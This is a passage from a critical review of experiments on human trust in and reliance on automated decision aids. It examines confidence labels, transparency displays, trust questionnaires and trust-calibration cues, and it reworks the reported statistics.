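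| Six experiments pooled | Rose | No change | Rose |

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), which also tested feedback about trust, again found that fuller disclosure made people more accurate.

### Whether this is calibration

The display's design may explain why people accept more good advice without rejecting more bad advice. The Recommender bases its labels and its advice on the same scores. If it misses the storm, it labels vehicle 1 "better" on time and puts a green border around that vehicle's bar. An operator who checks the advice against the labels and borders will therefore find that they support it, even when it is wrong. Only the missing symbol reveals the mistake, and the operator has to go back to the map to notice that it is missing.

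Users' stronger tendency to agree with the advice in the 2024 experiment can also be interpreted as reasonable, at least by the standard of getting the most missions right. The average hit and correct rejection rates imply that the fuller display moved response bias from about −0.25 to −0.36. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the most accurate cut-off for users of that display would be about −0.56, so they were still agreeing too rarely. At that cut-off they would have accepted 94 per cent of the good advice and caught only 66 per cent of the bad.

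If sensitivity had improved by the same amount and the lean had not changed, correct rejections would have risen to about 77 per cent. In effect, people used their better judgement to accept more good advice. That is sensible when rejecting a good plan does as much harm as accepting a bad one, but dangerous when a bad plan could kill people.

These results do not show calibrated trust in the sense the models need. Operators with specific trust would become warier on the missions where the aid was wrong, and their correct rejection rate would rise. The trust ratings do not show calibration either. In the 2024 experiment, they rose from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5 although the aid was equally reliable with both displays, and there is no evidence of which rating was appropriate for that reliability. The experiments support the view that disclosure improves decisions directly more than the view that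 it does so by calibrating trust.

### Limits of the series

The participants were mostly students, and they were still improving when the experiments ended. Experts might know better where to look for a missing factor, or they might no longer look for one.

The experiments always included fewer wrong recommendations than correct ones, which makes a change in correct rejections harder to detect than a change in hits. In each condition of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants saw only about 10 wrong recommendations, so rejecting one more raised a person's correct-rejection rate by about 10 percentage points. The larger 2024 experiment had 25 wrong recommendations per display. A cautious calculation from its averages and spread suggests that its results rule out a gain in correct rejections of more than about six points.

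The many repetitions also used the same laboratory, the same task and nearly the same display. They show that the increase in hits is not due to chance, but they don't show that it would occur with a different display or with operators who supervise an agent instead of judging separate proposals. The third experiment with nuclear crews gives reason not to assume that it would.

The most important limit is that the map was always right, and a careful reader of the fuller display could find a mistake in every wrong recommendation. These conditions are close to ideal for disclosure, which makes the failure to improve correct rejections more striking. Outside the laboratory, the aid and the operator's map may both rely on the same outdated weather report, and the bars would then match the map even though the recommendation was wrong.

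## Whether showing the machine's confidence helps people catch its errors

People in the vehicle experiments may have missed the aid's visible mistakes because they did not know when to look. A confidence display could show them when to look by giving the likelihood that each recommendation is right. It is the most direct test of trust calibration available, because people can read how far to trust the aid from a label instead of working it out from the aid's reasoning.

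### Pilots flying into ice

Ice can make an aircraft stall, and pilots must diagnose the problem quickly to respond correctly. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the icing status, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Accurate information helped, but inaccurate information left pilots worse off than those with no aid, especially when it came as a command.

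In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

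This result supports the models more strongly than most do, because the participants were professionals, the outcome mattered, and the researchers compared people's beliefs about the aid with its actual accuracy.

However, the pilots' method was cruder than the models imply. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, many rejected all low-confidence advice. That was a good policy with this aid, which was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high but only 25 per cent when it was low. If a pilot has only two possible responses, rejecting 100 low-confidence recommendations gives 75 correct decisions, compared with 25 from accepting them all. The policy still involves some disuse, because the pilot rejects 25 correct recommendations.

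The aid's low-confidence advice was wrong three times in four, so a designer who knew this could have made it recommend the opposite in those cases. The experiment therefore shows that people can act on a very strong warning. It is much weaker evidence about the usual case, in which low-confidence advice is still more likely to be right than wrong.

### Ratings that people ignored

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a simpler task so that they could calculate how well an ideal user would do. People judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in a pattern, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. In the first and third experiments the aid gave a verdict with a rating of its strength, such as "Orange 2.14", and in the second it gave only the verdict. The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants,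 and those in the third earned points for correct answers.

The aid improved people's sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that showed confidence ratings, and by 0.55 in the one that didn't. The ratings made no detectable difference. Across all three experiments, people fell 0.69 short of the best possible use of the aid's verdicts alone and 1.00 short of the best possible use of verdicts and ratings together. The difference, about 0.3, is how much the ratings would have added for an ideal user.

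A much simpler rule would also have worked. The experimenters generated the ratings from two bell curves three standard deviations apart, so the odds that a verdict was right were

odds = *e*^(3 × rating)

A rating of 2.14 means the odds that the aid is right are about 600 to 1, while a rating of 0.2 means they are less than 2 to 1. People working alone were right about 84 per cent of the time, so they were more accurate than the aid on the roughly 15 per cent of images where the rating was below about 0.55. Someone who followed their own judgement on those images and the aid on all the others would have been right about 96 per cent of the time. The participants, with the aid's help, were right about 90 per cent of the time, which is less than the 93 per cent they would have scored by always following the aid.

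Participants knew only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct, so they might not have known how to interpret a 0.2. But *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested several other ways of expressing the aid's certainty, including odds, confidence ratings and words, and performance was similarly poor with all of them. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people disregarded the ratings to avoid the effort of remembering them. Whatever the reason, the failure came at the first step, because people did not use the information on the screen.

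### Labels that people used

The students in the 2024 vehicle experiment used the confidence information, but it didn't help them. Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 of their 131 students whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. The students learned in training that these labels meant 60 and 90 per cent. The other 64 students saw no labels. Each label applied to half of the 200 missions and matched the aid's actual accuracy exactly, so the aid was right 75 per cent of the time overall.

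Overall, the two groups performed almost identically. Hit rates were 0.89 with labels and 0.88 without, correct rejection rates were 0.72 and 0.73, and sensitivity was 1.98 and 1.99. Decision time, workload and trust did not differ significantly either.

Within the group that saw labels, though, behaviour changed from mission to mission:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
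| Correct recommendations, per display | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Hit rate | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time per correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

When the aid's confidence was high, students accepted more of its advice, both good and bad, and were no better at telling the two apart. Their behaviour, at least, showed the temporal specificity that Lee and See asked for. It is unknown whether their trust also changed with the aid's confidence, because they rated their trust only after each block of 100 missions.

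The sensitivity figures are slightly too low for the highly confident missions. With only five wrong recommendations per display, the standard correction for perfect scores lowers d′ more than it does with 20. This could hide a real difference, but it is unlikely to be a large one.

Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that the labels and the fuller display would work together. A "somewhat confident" label would prompt the student to study the bars, where the aid's mistake was visible. It didn't happen. On those missions, students rejected 74 per cent of the bad advice with the sparser display and 75 per cent with the fuller one. With or without labels, the fuller display raised hits but not correct rejections. (One summary table in the paper prints the hit rates for the two displays the wrong way round, but the detailed results and the text agree that they rose.)

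The students took 1.7 seconds longer over "somewhat confident" missions, and they may have spent that time on extra checking. The mix of decisions could also explain some of the delay, if finding an error takes longer than confirming good advice. The researchers timed only correct decisions, and about a third of those were rejections on "somewhat confident" missions, compared with about 7 per cent on the others.

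### What a confidence label is worth

It would be easy to conclude that the students used the labels badly. In fact the labels had little to offer them.

Of 50 highly confident recommendations, 45 are right, and of 50 somewhat confident ones, 30 are right. Someone with no other information should therefore accept all 100, with or without the labels, and would make 75 correct decisions. Rejecting the less confident half, as McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did, would give 45 + 20 = 65. A label can change the best choice between two options only if it moves the chance that the advice is right across 50 per cent. The pilots' display did that but the students' labels did not, so the two experiments don't really conflict.

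Confidence labels can still help if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that accepting a bad plan does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Accepting all 100 recommendations then causes 25 × 3 = 75 units of harm, and rejecting them all also causes 75. Accepting only the highly confident ones causes 5 × 3 + 30 = 45, which is 40 per cent less. The same labels are useless to a person who counts both mistakes equally. The vehicle task counted them equally, so it could not show this benefit.

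The students could also inspect the map, which allows a person to demand less evidence before accepting confident advice and more before accepting doubtful advice. With a sensitivity of 1.9, about what the students achieved, the most accurate cut-offs are −0.2 for "somewhat confident" advice and −1.2 for "highly confident" advice. The students' actual cut-offs were −0.23 and −0.53, so their cut-off for "somewhat confident" advice was almost ideal, but they were much too suspicious of "highly confident" advice.

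Even perfect cut-offs would have raised accuracy only to 88.0 per cent, from 86.4 per cent with the best single cut-off without labels. An experiment of this size probably could not detect a difference of less than two missions in 100. People using the ideal cut-off for highly confident advice would also catch only about 42 per cent of the errors in that advice, which could be a serious drawback if the aid is confident because it lacks some crucial piece of information.

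For a label to be worth much more, it has to direct checking. Suppose that an operator who checks a recommendation always finds the right answer, and accepts whatever there is no time to check. With the labels, the operator checks the doubtful advice first. This gives the following numbers of correct decisions in 100 missions:

| Missions the operator can check | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
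| 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 25 | 81 | 85 |
| 50 | 88 | 95 |
| 75 | 94 | 98 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The labels help most when someone can check about half the missions, and they don't help someone who can check all of them or none. The students had 25 seconds per mission and typically used about 11, so they had time to examine every recommendation. This puts them close to the bottom row, although their checking was far from perfect.

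The labels could still have saved the students effort. In training, they chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time with no aid, so "somewhat confident" advice was less accurate than their own judgement. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* likewise found that aids improved people's discrimination when they were right 85 or 96 per cent of the time, but not when they were right 60 per cent of the time. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) found that people performed closer to the ideal with a poor aid, but only because the ideal way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it. In the vehicle task, a student who accepted all highly confident advice without checking it, and worked out the other missions alone, would have scored between 86 and 87 per cent. The students with labels scored about 85 per cent, and they still spent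 ten seconds on missions where the aid was highly confident.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may help more when people are busy. In several experiments, graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", worked better than on-off alarms, and the participants had a second task to attend to. But Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 paper lists other experiments in which grading did not help, including a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk that Tatasciore and colleagues count as a success. Nobody has yet added a second task to the vehicle experiment with labels, although according to the table above, that is when the labels should begin to help.

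Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, built a task in which people have 12 minutes to classify 30 entities on a surveillance display while the evidence keeps changing. They plan to add an AI system that estimates its own reliability in each situation, which may make the task a suitable test of this question. So far they have collected only a baseline from 35 people working without the AI, who classified about 81 per cent of the entities correctly.

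Directing people to the cases the machine is unsure about helps only if they can also do better on those cases than the machine. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), confidence scores from a learned model changed what people accepted but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the model.

### Steering clear of other ships

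In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested confidence ratings with a different task and also found no benefit. Students steered a ship on a screen while another ship approached. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to act. In the experiment on confidence, 32 of the 40 encounters called for a turn, and Caskade recommended the better direction in 24 of those 32 (75 per cent). About half of the 56 students saw a confidence rating with each recommendation.

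Students who saw the ratings followed 75 per cent of the recommended turns, and those who did not followed 72 per cent. When Caskade was wrong, students who saw the ratings followed it more often, 61 per cent of the time against 51 per cent. This difference was not statistically significant, but with eight errors per person the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Neither trust nor safety, measured as the distance by which the ships missed each other, differed significantly between the groups.

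The ratings had the same limitation as the labels in the vehicle experiment, and a further one:

| Confidence shown | How often Caskade was right |
|---|---|
| 65–69% | 59% |
| 70–74% | 73% |
| 75–80% | 100% |

Students were better off following the advice in every band. The ratings also covered a range of only 15 points, while the aid's true accuracy varied by about 40. A student who took a rating of 78 per cent literally would have expected about one error in five, but there were none. Students who matched their trust to the display would therefore have trusted the best advice too little. Because the display was poorly calibrated, the experiment's null result is weaker evidence about well-calibrated displays than the vehicle experiment's result.

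The ratings may also have given people little new information. Across both groups, students followed Caskade on 81 per cent of easy encounters, 73 per cent of moderate ones and 64 per cent of hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would rely on the aid more when a problem was difficult. They suggest that students learned from feedback that Caskade was less reliable on hard problems, in which case students could adjust their reliance without any rating.

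Pharmer and colleagues report more success with an explanation given before the task. In another experiment, 72 students used a version of Caskade that was right on 28 of 32 turns. They learned beforehand that it weighed safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation, which generally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. An earlier version had ignored those rules, and students had often refused its advice to turn left. With the new version, they accepted 61 per cent of its correct advice to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in the earlier study. They also followed only 68 per cent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85 per cent before. The models predict this increase in both hits and correct rejections, but the vehicle experiments did not find it.

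The comparison can't support that conclusion. The researchers compared a new group of students with a group from a study published in 2020, rather than randomly assigning students to receive the explanation. They had also changed both the aid's algorithm and what they told people about it. The students may have followed the new Caskade more because its advice was more acceptable. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations.

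The paper's account of the earlier study is also inconsistent. Its introduction reports that students had accepted 63 per cent of the advice to turn left, not 48 per cent, and compared with 63 per cent there was no improvement. The paper also first reports that the explanation made students' manoeuvres safer, and later that safety was unchanged. A fair test would give the same version of Caskade to two randomly assigned groups and explain its rule to only one of them.

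## Whether trust explains how people use advice, and whether correcting it helps

Disclosure can improve decisions without changing trust, so the models need separate evidence that trust affects how people use advice. Researchers have compared trust ratings with behaviour and found that the ratings predict it poorly. Some have also tried to correct people's trust directly, and the correction that worked best came close to telling people what to do.

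### How closely trust and reliance go together

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews experiments that measured both people's trust in an aid and their reliance on it, which the paper calls dependence. The average correlation between the two was low. Pharmer and colleagues, who found fairly low correlations in their own ship experiments, report that this average was not significant. Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied an aid's reliability. People trusted the more reliable aids more and used them more, but reliability affected trust over twice as much as it affected use.

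Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), contains an earlier version of the review that lists the individual results. The 25 correlations between trust and reliance range from −.23 to .71 and average about .15, so trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. Some of the studies were very small. The .71 correlation came from six people, and another six-person experiment in the same 1996 paper gave −.16.

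Correlations across people are an imperfect test of the models, because two people who trust an aid equally may rate their trust differently, one as 5 out of 7 and the other as 3. According to the models, each person's trust should follow the aid's capability and their reliance should follow their trust, so the experiments that varied the aid's reliability are more relevant.

Their result is less damaging than it looks. If reliability affected reliance only through trust, its effect on reliance would still be the smaller of the two, because other things also influence reliance. With both effects measured in standard deviations, and assuming straight-line relationships,

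effect on reliance = *r* × effect on trust

where *r* is the correlation between trust and reliance among people using the same aid. If *r* is .15, the effect on reliance should be about a seventh of the effect on trust. In fact it was nearer a half. The calculation is rough, since the two figures come from different sets of experiments, but it suggests that reliability changes reliance largely by a route that trust ratings miss. People may simply notice more errors and check more often, for example.

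Some studies do support the models. Patton cites three in which trust statistically accounted for some of the effect of reliability on reliance. One of them, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and colleagues, 2017), proposes that this happens only when people face a clear choice and relying on the aid carries some risk. If so, experiments with nothing at stake would underestimate how much trust matters.

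### What else drives reliance

In principle, people's confidence in their own ability matters as much as their trust in the aid. Suppose two operators both expect the vehicle-planning aid to be right 75 per cent of the time. Without it, one expects to be right 85 per cent of the time and the other expects to be right 65 per cent of the time. When their own choice differs from the aid's, the first operator should overrule the aid and the second should accept its choice, although they trust it equally.

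Early studies by Lee and Moray and by Riley found evidence that people decide whether to use automation by comparing their trust in it with their self-confidence, and Patton's experiments support this. In a simulated warehouse, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the task harder did not change how much they used the automation, but it did not change their self-confidence either.

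An operator with perfectly calibrated trust will still use the aid badly if they misjudge their own ability, and people often do. Patton reports that Riley found that self-confidence influenced use of automation but did not accurately reflect competence. The levels of the SAT model describe what the machine should disclose about itself, which does not directly correct an operator's misjudgment of their own ability.

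High workload can also lead people to use an aid regardless of how much they trust it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once, any of which they could hand over to automation. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high.

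Use of the automation also depended on the task. Each task came up in 68 trials. Without any prompt, the aviators handed over resource management in 59 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, so their use was poorly calibrated as well as unrelated to their trust. But seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, and each trial lasted only about five minutes.

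The effect of workload on trust itself is unclear. In the three relevant experiments that Patton reviewed, trust rose with workload in one, fell in another and stayed the same in the third.

### Whether the questionnaires are to blame

Answers to trust questionnaires certainly contain some random noise, which weakens their correlation with reliance. Trust could therefore drive reliance, as the models claim, more strongly than the correlation suggests. But if reliability affected reliance only through trust, about 70 per cent of the variation in trust scores would have to be noise to produce both of Patton and Wickens's results. Even then, trust would account for only about 7 per cent of the differences in measured reliance.

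The timing of trust measurements is a more plausible explanation. Most experimenters ask about trust after a block of decisions, when people may have forgotten how they felt about any one of them. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, measured trust before each decision, after its outcome, and after each block of ten.

Participants advised a school on whether to close for snow. Closing was the right decision if at least six inches fell. A fictitious weather service gave a forecast, and following it led to the right decision either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Everyone completed one block with the forecast alone and another that also showed raw data: coloured icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm.

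In the first experiment, with 208 participants, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, with 163 participants, the data agreed with the snow that actually fell, so a careful participant could in principle spot the bad forecasts.

| | Trust before deciding | Trust after outcome | Trust at end of block | Following the forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
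| Adding raw data, experiment 1 | Rose | Rose | No change | No change | Fell |
| Adding raw data, experiment 2 | Rose | Rose | Rose | Fell | No change |
| Higher reliability, experiment 1 | No change | No clear change | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Higher reliability, experiment 2 | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose |

Even when people were asked about trust immediately before the decision, their ratings did not match their use of the forecasts. In the second experiment, showing people raw data made them report more trust in the forecasts but follow them less. They may have been rating the whole display, including the data they used to second-guess the forecasts, rather than the forecasts alone. Either way, a designer who saw only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that raw data made people follow the forecasts more.

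In both experiments, more than half of the participants also thought the service that showed its raw data was more accurate, although the two were equally accurate. About four in five preferred the service that showed its data.

Short's design also tests whether disclosure widens the difference in trust between a good aid and a poor one, as the SAT model predicts. In the second experiment, people who saw only forecasts rated their trust in the 90 per cent reliable service 0.84 points higher than in the 70 per cent one, on a six-point scale. When they also saw raw data, the difference halved to about 0.42 points, although the data could expose errors. The first experiment gave the models a little support, since the difference in trust before each decision grew with disclosure from almost nothing to about 0.2 points. Short considers the halving consistent with Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle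 experiment, but that experiment found a narrower gap in hit rates, not in trust ratings.

The evidence for the drop in reliance is weaker than the evidence for the rise in trust. Short used different forecasts in the blocks with and without raw data. At 70 per cent reliability, the forecasts with raw data averaged 1.6 inches from the six-inch cut-off and those without averaged 1.9 inches, and people were less likely to follow forecasts near the cut-off. Closeness to the cut-off can't fully explain the drop, because the same forecasts produced no drop in the first experiment. However, the difference in reliance between the two experiments was not significant.

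Short also concludes that reliability and disclosure affected trust more than they affected reliance, as in Patton and Wickens's review. But the effect sizes behind that conclusion include differences between people that are unrelated to reliability or disclosure. Without those differences, the gap between trust and reliance is much smaller. The models explain 6 per cent of the variation in final trust and 4 per cent in reliance in the first experiment, and 12 and 9 per cent in the second.

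A better test would ask people, before each decision, how likely the recommendation is to be right and how likely they are to be right without it. If their answers predicted their choices poorly even when mistakes cost money, trust could be at most a minor cause of reliance. If the answers predicted choices well, the problem would be the usual questionnaires, but researchers would still need to change trust and see whether reliance changed too.

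### Better-matched trust without better decisions

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment that did change trust. Its 161 student participants supervised four drones whose software labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. Students could accept a label or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Half the students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

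Without this information, students who had an unreliable drone gave all four drones similar trust ratings, so the fourth drone's mistakes lowered trust in the three perfect ones. With it, the ratings came closer to each drone's real accuracy, which is an improvement in functional specificity. Performance improved only slightly, and Shaw concludes that the better-matched trust did not lead to better results.

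The experiment tests the link from trust to behaviour more directly than any correlation does, because the information improved the match between trust and reliability. It is not conclusive, because calibrated trust may help people decide when to check without making them better at checking. Students who knew which drone to doubt still had to identify the vehicle from a brief look at a photograph.

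### Telling people to slow down

The Australian vehicle researchers tried correcting trust during the task in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*. When their trust was inappropriate, half of the participants received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. All participants used both a sparser and a fuller display. The feedback did not make people more accurate or increase the benefit of the fuller display.

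The message may have failed to change people's trust, or it may have changed their trust without helping them find the aid's mistakes. The second possibility fits the earlier vehicle experiments, in which people had time to check but still missed errors that a careful reader could have found. People who are told to look harder still don't learn where to look. In the experiment that tested the message, the fuller display improved accuracy by giving people more information about the advice, while telling them to be careful did not help.

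### Cues triggered by behaviour

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had more success with cues that appear only when a person seems to trust a machine too much. Their detection rule uses the machine's chance of success (*A*), the person's chance of success by hand (*M*), and the person's estimates of *A* and *M* (*T* and *S*, respectively).

- Over-trust: *T* > *S*, although *A* < *M*. The person thinks the machine is better, but it is worse.
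- Under-trust: *T* < *S*, although *A* > *M*. The person thinks the machine is worse, but it is better.

The system assumes that a person who uses the machine believes *T* > *S* and that a person who works by hand believes the opposite, without measuring *T* or *S*. It does require information on which of *A* and *M* is actually larger.

In an online simulation, participants flew a drone along a road to check for potholes. At each checkpoint they could let the drone inspect the road or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and its accuracy dropped to 50 per cent, while people examining the photographs remained more than 80 per cent accurate. A gauge on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

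During the storm, the system flagged each choice to use the drone. It showed a cue only when the current choice and at least one of the previous two were flagged. Okamura and Yamada randomly assigned people to one of four cues or to no cue. The written cue was "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Sensitivity (d′), storm | Accuracy, storm |
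|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Without a cue, people kept using the drone even though the storm was obvious and the gauge showed that the drone's reliability had collapsed, so continuous disclosure failed to correct their reliance. All four cues led people to inspect by hand more often than they had in good weather. Only the written message produced significantly better sensitivity than no cue, and the differences in accuracy were not significant.

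Switching from the drone to the photographs explains nearly all of these gains, so people didn't need to become better at judging potholes. Those who inspected the photographs by hand in the storm were right about 88 per cent of the time. Someone who did this at 63 per cent of checkpoints and used the drone at the rest would score about 74 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the group with the written message. The same calculation for the group without cues gives 58 per cent, close to its actual score of 60.

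It is less clear that the cues calibrated trust. Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from the choice between drone and photograph, so they could not separate a change in trust from a change in behaviour. Because there were only two options, a message criticising one practically recommended the other, and people could follow it without changing their opinion of the drone. The Australian message offered no such alternative, which may be why it failed.

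The rule can also flag people for over-trust when they use the drone for other reasons. Someone may correctly believe that the drone is right half the time but wrongly expect to do worse by hand. That person has calibrated trust and too little self-confidence. Someone else may use the drone because it is quicker, which was tempting in a task with a time limit.

Another weakness is that Okamura and Yamada analysed only 116 of the 194 people who started, because the other 78 flew too far off course to finish in time. The remaining groups had between 18 and 29 members, and if some cues affected who finished, the groups were no longer properly randomised. The experiment also tested only over-trust. Any message that makes people use the machine less will look like calibration when the machine is bad, so a proper test must also check whether the system gets people to use a good machine that they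 are neglecting.

The same approach would be hard to use where nobody knows whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right. Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating the person's ability from practice sessions and the machine's from its sensors and algorithms. A designer with good estimates of both could also recommend the better option without diagnosing the person's trust.

Okamura and Yamada followed this experiment with *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* and a further paper in 2020, but neither is an independent replication. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes a newer design that aims to adjust trust in real time by estimating both the machine's capability and the person's trust. According to its title, self-assessment raised trust, which does not by itself show better calibration.

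## Models supported by surveys, simulations and small testbeds

A system that adjusts people's trust during a task needs a model of how trust forms, and researchers keep proposing new ones. Some support their models with a survey, a simulation or a small experiment. Even sound evidence of this kind can leave a model untested, because the researchers may not have compared people's trust with what the machine can do.

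### Asking people whether their trust is right

In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) proposes a model close to the usual causal chain. In this model, people who find an AI system explainable and transparent feel that they understand it. This sense of understanding and perceived accuracy lead to trust, trust leads to calibration, and calibration leads to reliance. In May and June 2026, 342 AI users in South Korea answered an online questionnaire about an AI system they chose, and their answers were consistent with all ten hypotheses.

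Rehman did not record which systems people had chosen, so nobody could check how accurate those systems were. Rehman measured trust calibration by people's agreement with statements about their own trust, including "I rely on the system appropriately". Rehman acknowledges this and describes the result as perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration.

The correlation between trust and perceived calibration was 0.63, which is high but hard to reconcile with the meaning of calibration. Extra trust improves calibration only for people who trust a system too little, so in a group that also includes people who trust it too much, real calibration need not rise with trust. The correlation makes more sense if people who trust a system also feel sure that their trust is justified, which Rehman accepts as a possible explanation.

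The survey can't establish the order of the steps either. In the last part of the model, trust is the only predictor of calibration, and calibration is the only predictor of reliance. With a single predictor, a standardised path coefficient is the correlation between the two variables. The coefficients of 0.63 and 0.60 would therefore be almost the same if the arrows ran from reliance to perceived calibration to trust. For example, someone who uses a chatbot every day may conclude that daily use must be appropriate, and say they trust the chatbot for that reason.

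Even if the arrows do run the right way, the whole chain carries very little. Multiplying the coefficients from explainability to reliance gives

0.35 × 0.39 × 0.63 × 0.60 ≈ 0.05

By this route, a person who rates a system's explainability one standard deviation above average would report relying on it only 0.05 standard deviations more.

The survey is more useful as a guide to what people say matters to them. Trust was more strongly associated with perceived accuracy (0.49) than with understanding (0.39). Explainability was much more strongly associated with understanding among people who said they knew a lot about AI (0.54) than among those who said they knew little (0.16). Experiments could follow up both findings. To study calibration with a survey, researchers would have to ask users of one system how often it is right and compare their answers with its actual accuracy.

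### Simulating a team

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulate their model using system dynamics, a method that uses equations to track how quantities change and affect one another. The quantities are the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, trust, the authority delegated to the AI, and the person's workload. They report no human participants.

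In the scenario, an officer and an AI have an hour to plan a cyberattack on the air defences of a coastal city. They must judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The hour starts with trust (*T*) at 0.40, shared awareness (*S*) at 0.25 and uncertainty about the environment (σ) at 0.35. The AI's authority (*U*) changes according to

d*U*/d*t* = 0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25σ

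At the start this comes to 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so authority begins to rise. It rises gradually for about half an hour, then drops abruptly when trust collapses. The attack looks proportionate for only 44 per cent of the hour, so the team would have to delay it, abandon it or plan again.

Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective, partly because the AI loses autonomy when uncertainty is high, in line with military doctrine. But the simulation can't confirm that assumption, because its designers built it in by putting a minus sign in front of σ.

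The equation for trust raises a different problem. As printed, it is

d*T*/d*t* = δ₁ × PG − δ₂ × EQ

PG compares the AI's competence with the person's. If EQ means explanation quality, which the scenario sets at 0.75, better explanations lower trust. EQ may instead mean how far explanations fall short, which would fit the accompanying text better. Either way, trust has no target, unlike in the simplest equation for calibration. It can rise past the warranted level, so *T* behaves like plain trust, although Maathuis and Cools call it "trust calibration".

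A simulation can still reveal consequences that are hard to see in the equations, such as the abrupt loss of authority, which would be worth looking for in real teams. Researchers can also fit the constants to data, as Lee and Moray did in 1994 with the behaviour of real operators. Maathuis and Cools cite one result that a fitted model would have to reproduce. In a simulated search and rescue, van den Bosch and colleagues found that exercises in learning together improved people's understanding of a robot, but not necessarily the team's performance.

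### One study in a new testbed

In 2022, Bobko, Hirshfield and Eloy published a framework for calibrated trust together with a testbed, a task whose settings researchers can change. They used it to study how a working agent's transparency and reliability affect people. Participants trusted the agent more when it was more reliable. They felt more positive and reported less workload when transparency was high than when it was low. The researchers concluded that the results support the idea that transparency leads to calibrated trust.

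Studying transparency and reliability together is the right approach, but higher trust in a more reliable agent shows only that people noticed how well it performed. The result supports transparency only if the more transparent display widened the difference in trust between the more and less reliable agents. The positive feelings are ambiguous too, since a display that people enjoy using could raise their trust in a poor agent as easily as in a good one.

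The testbed may prove more valuable than this first study, because other laboratories can rerun the same task with a different agent or display. That would help with a persistent problem in the Army's research, where tasks and displays changed between experiments.

Small experiments of this kind are easy to misread. Suppose 56 people search a simulated building with an AI partner that communicates in one of four styles, with 14 people assigned to each style. Like the studies with a few nuclear crews, this experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between two styles (about 1.1 standard deviations), so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the styles don't differ.

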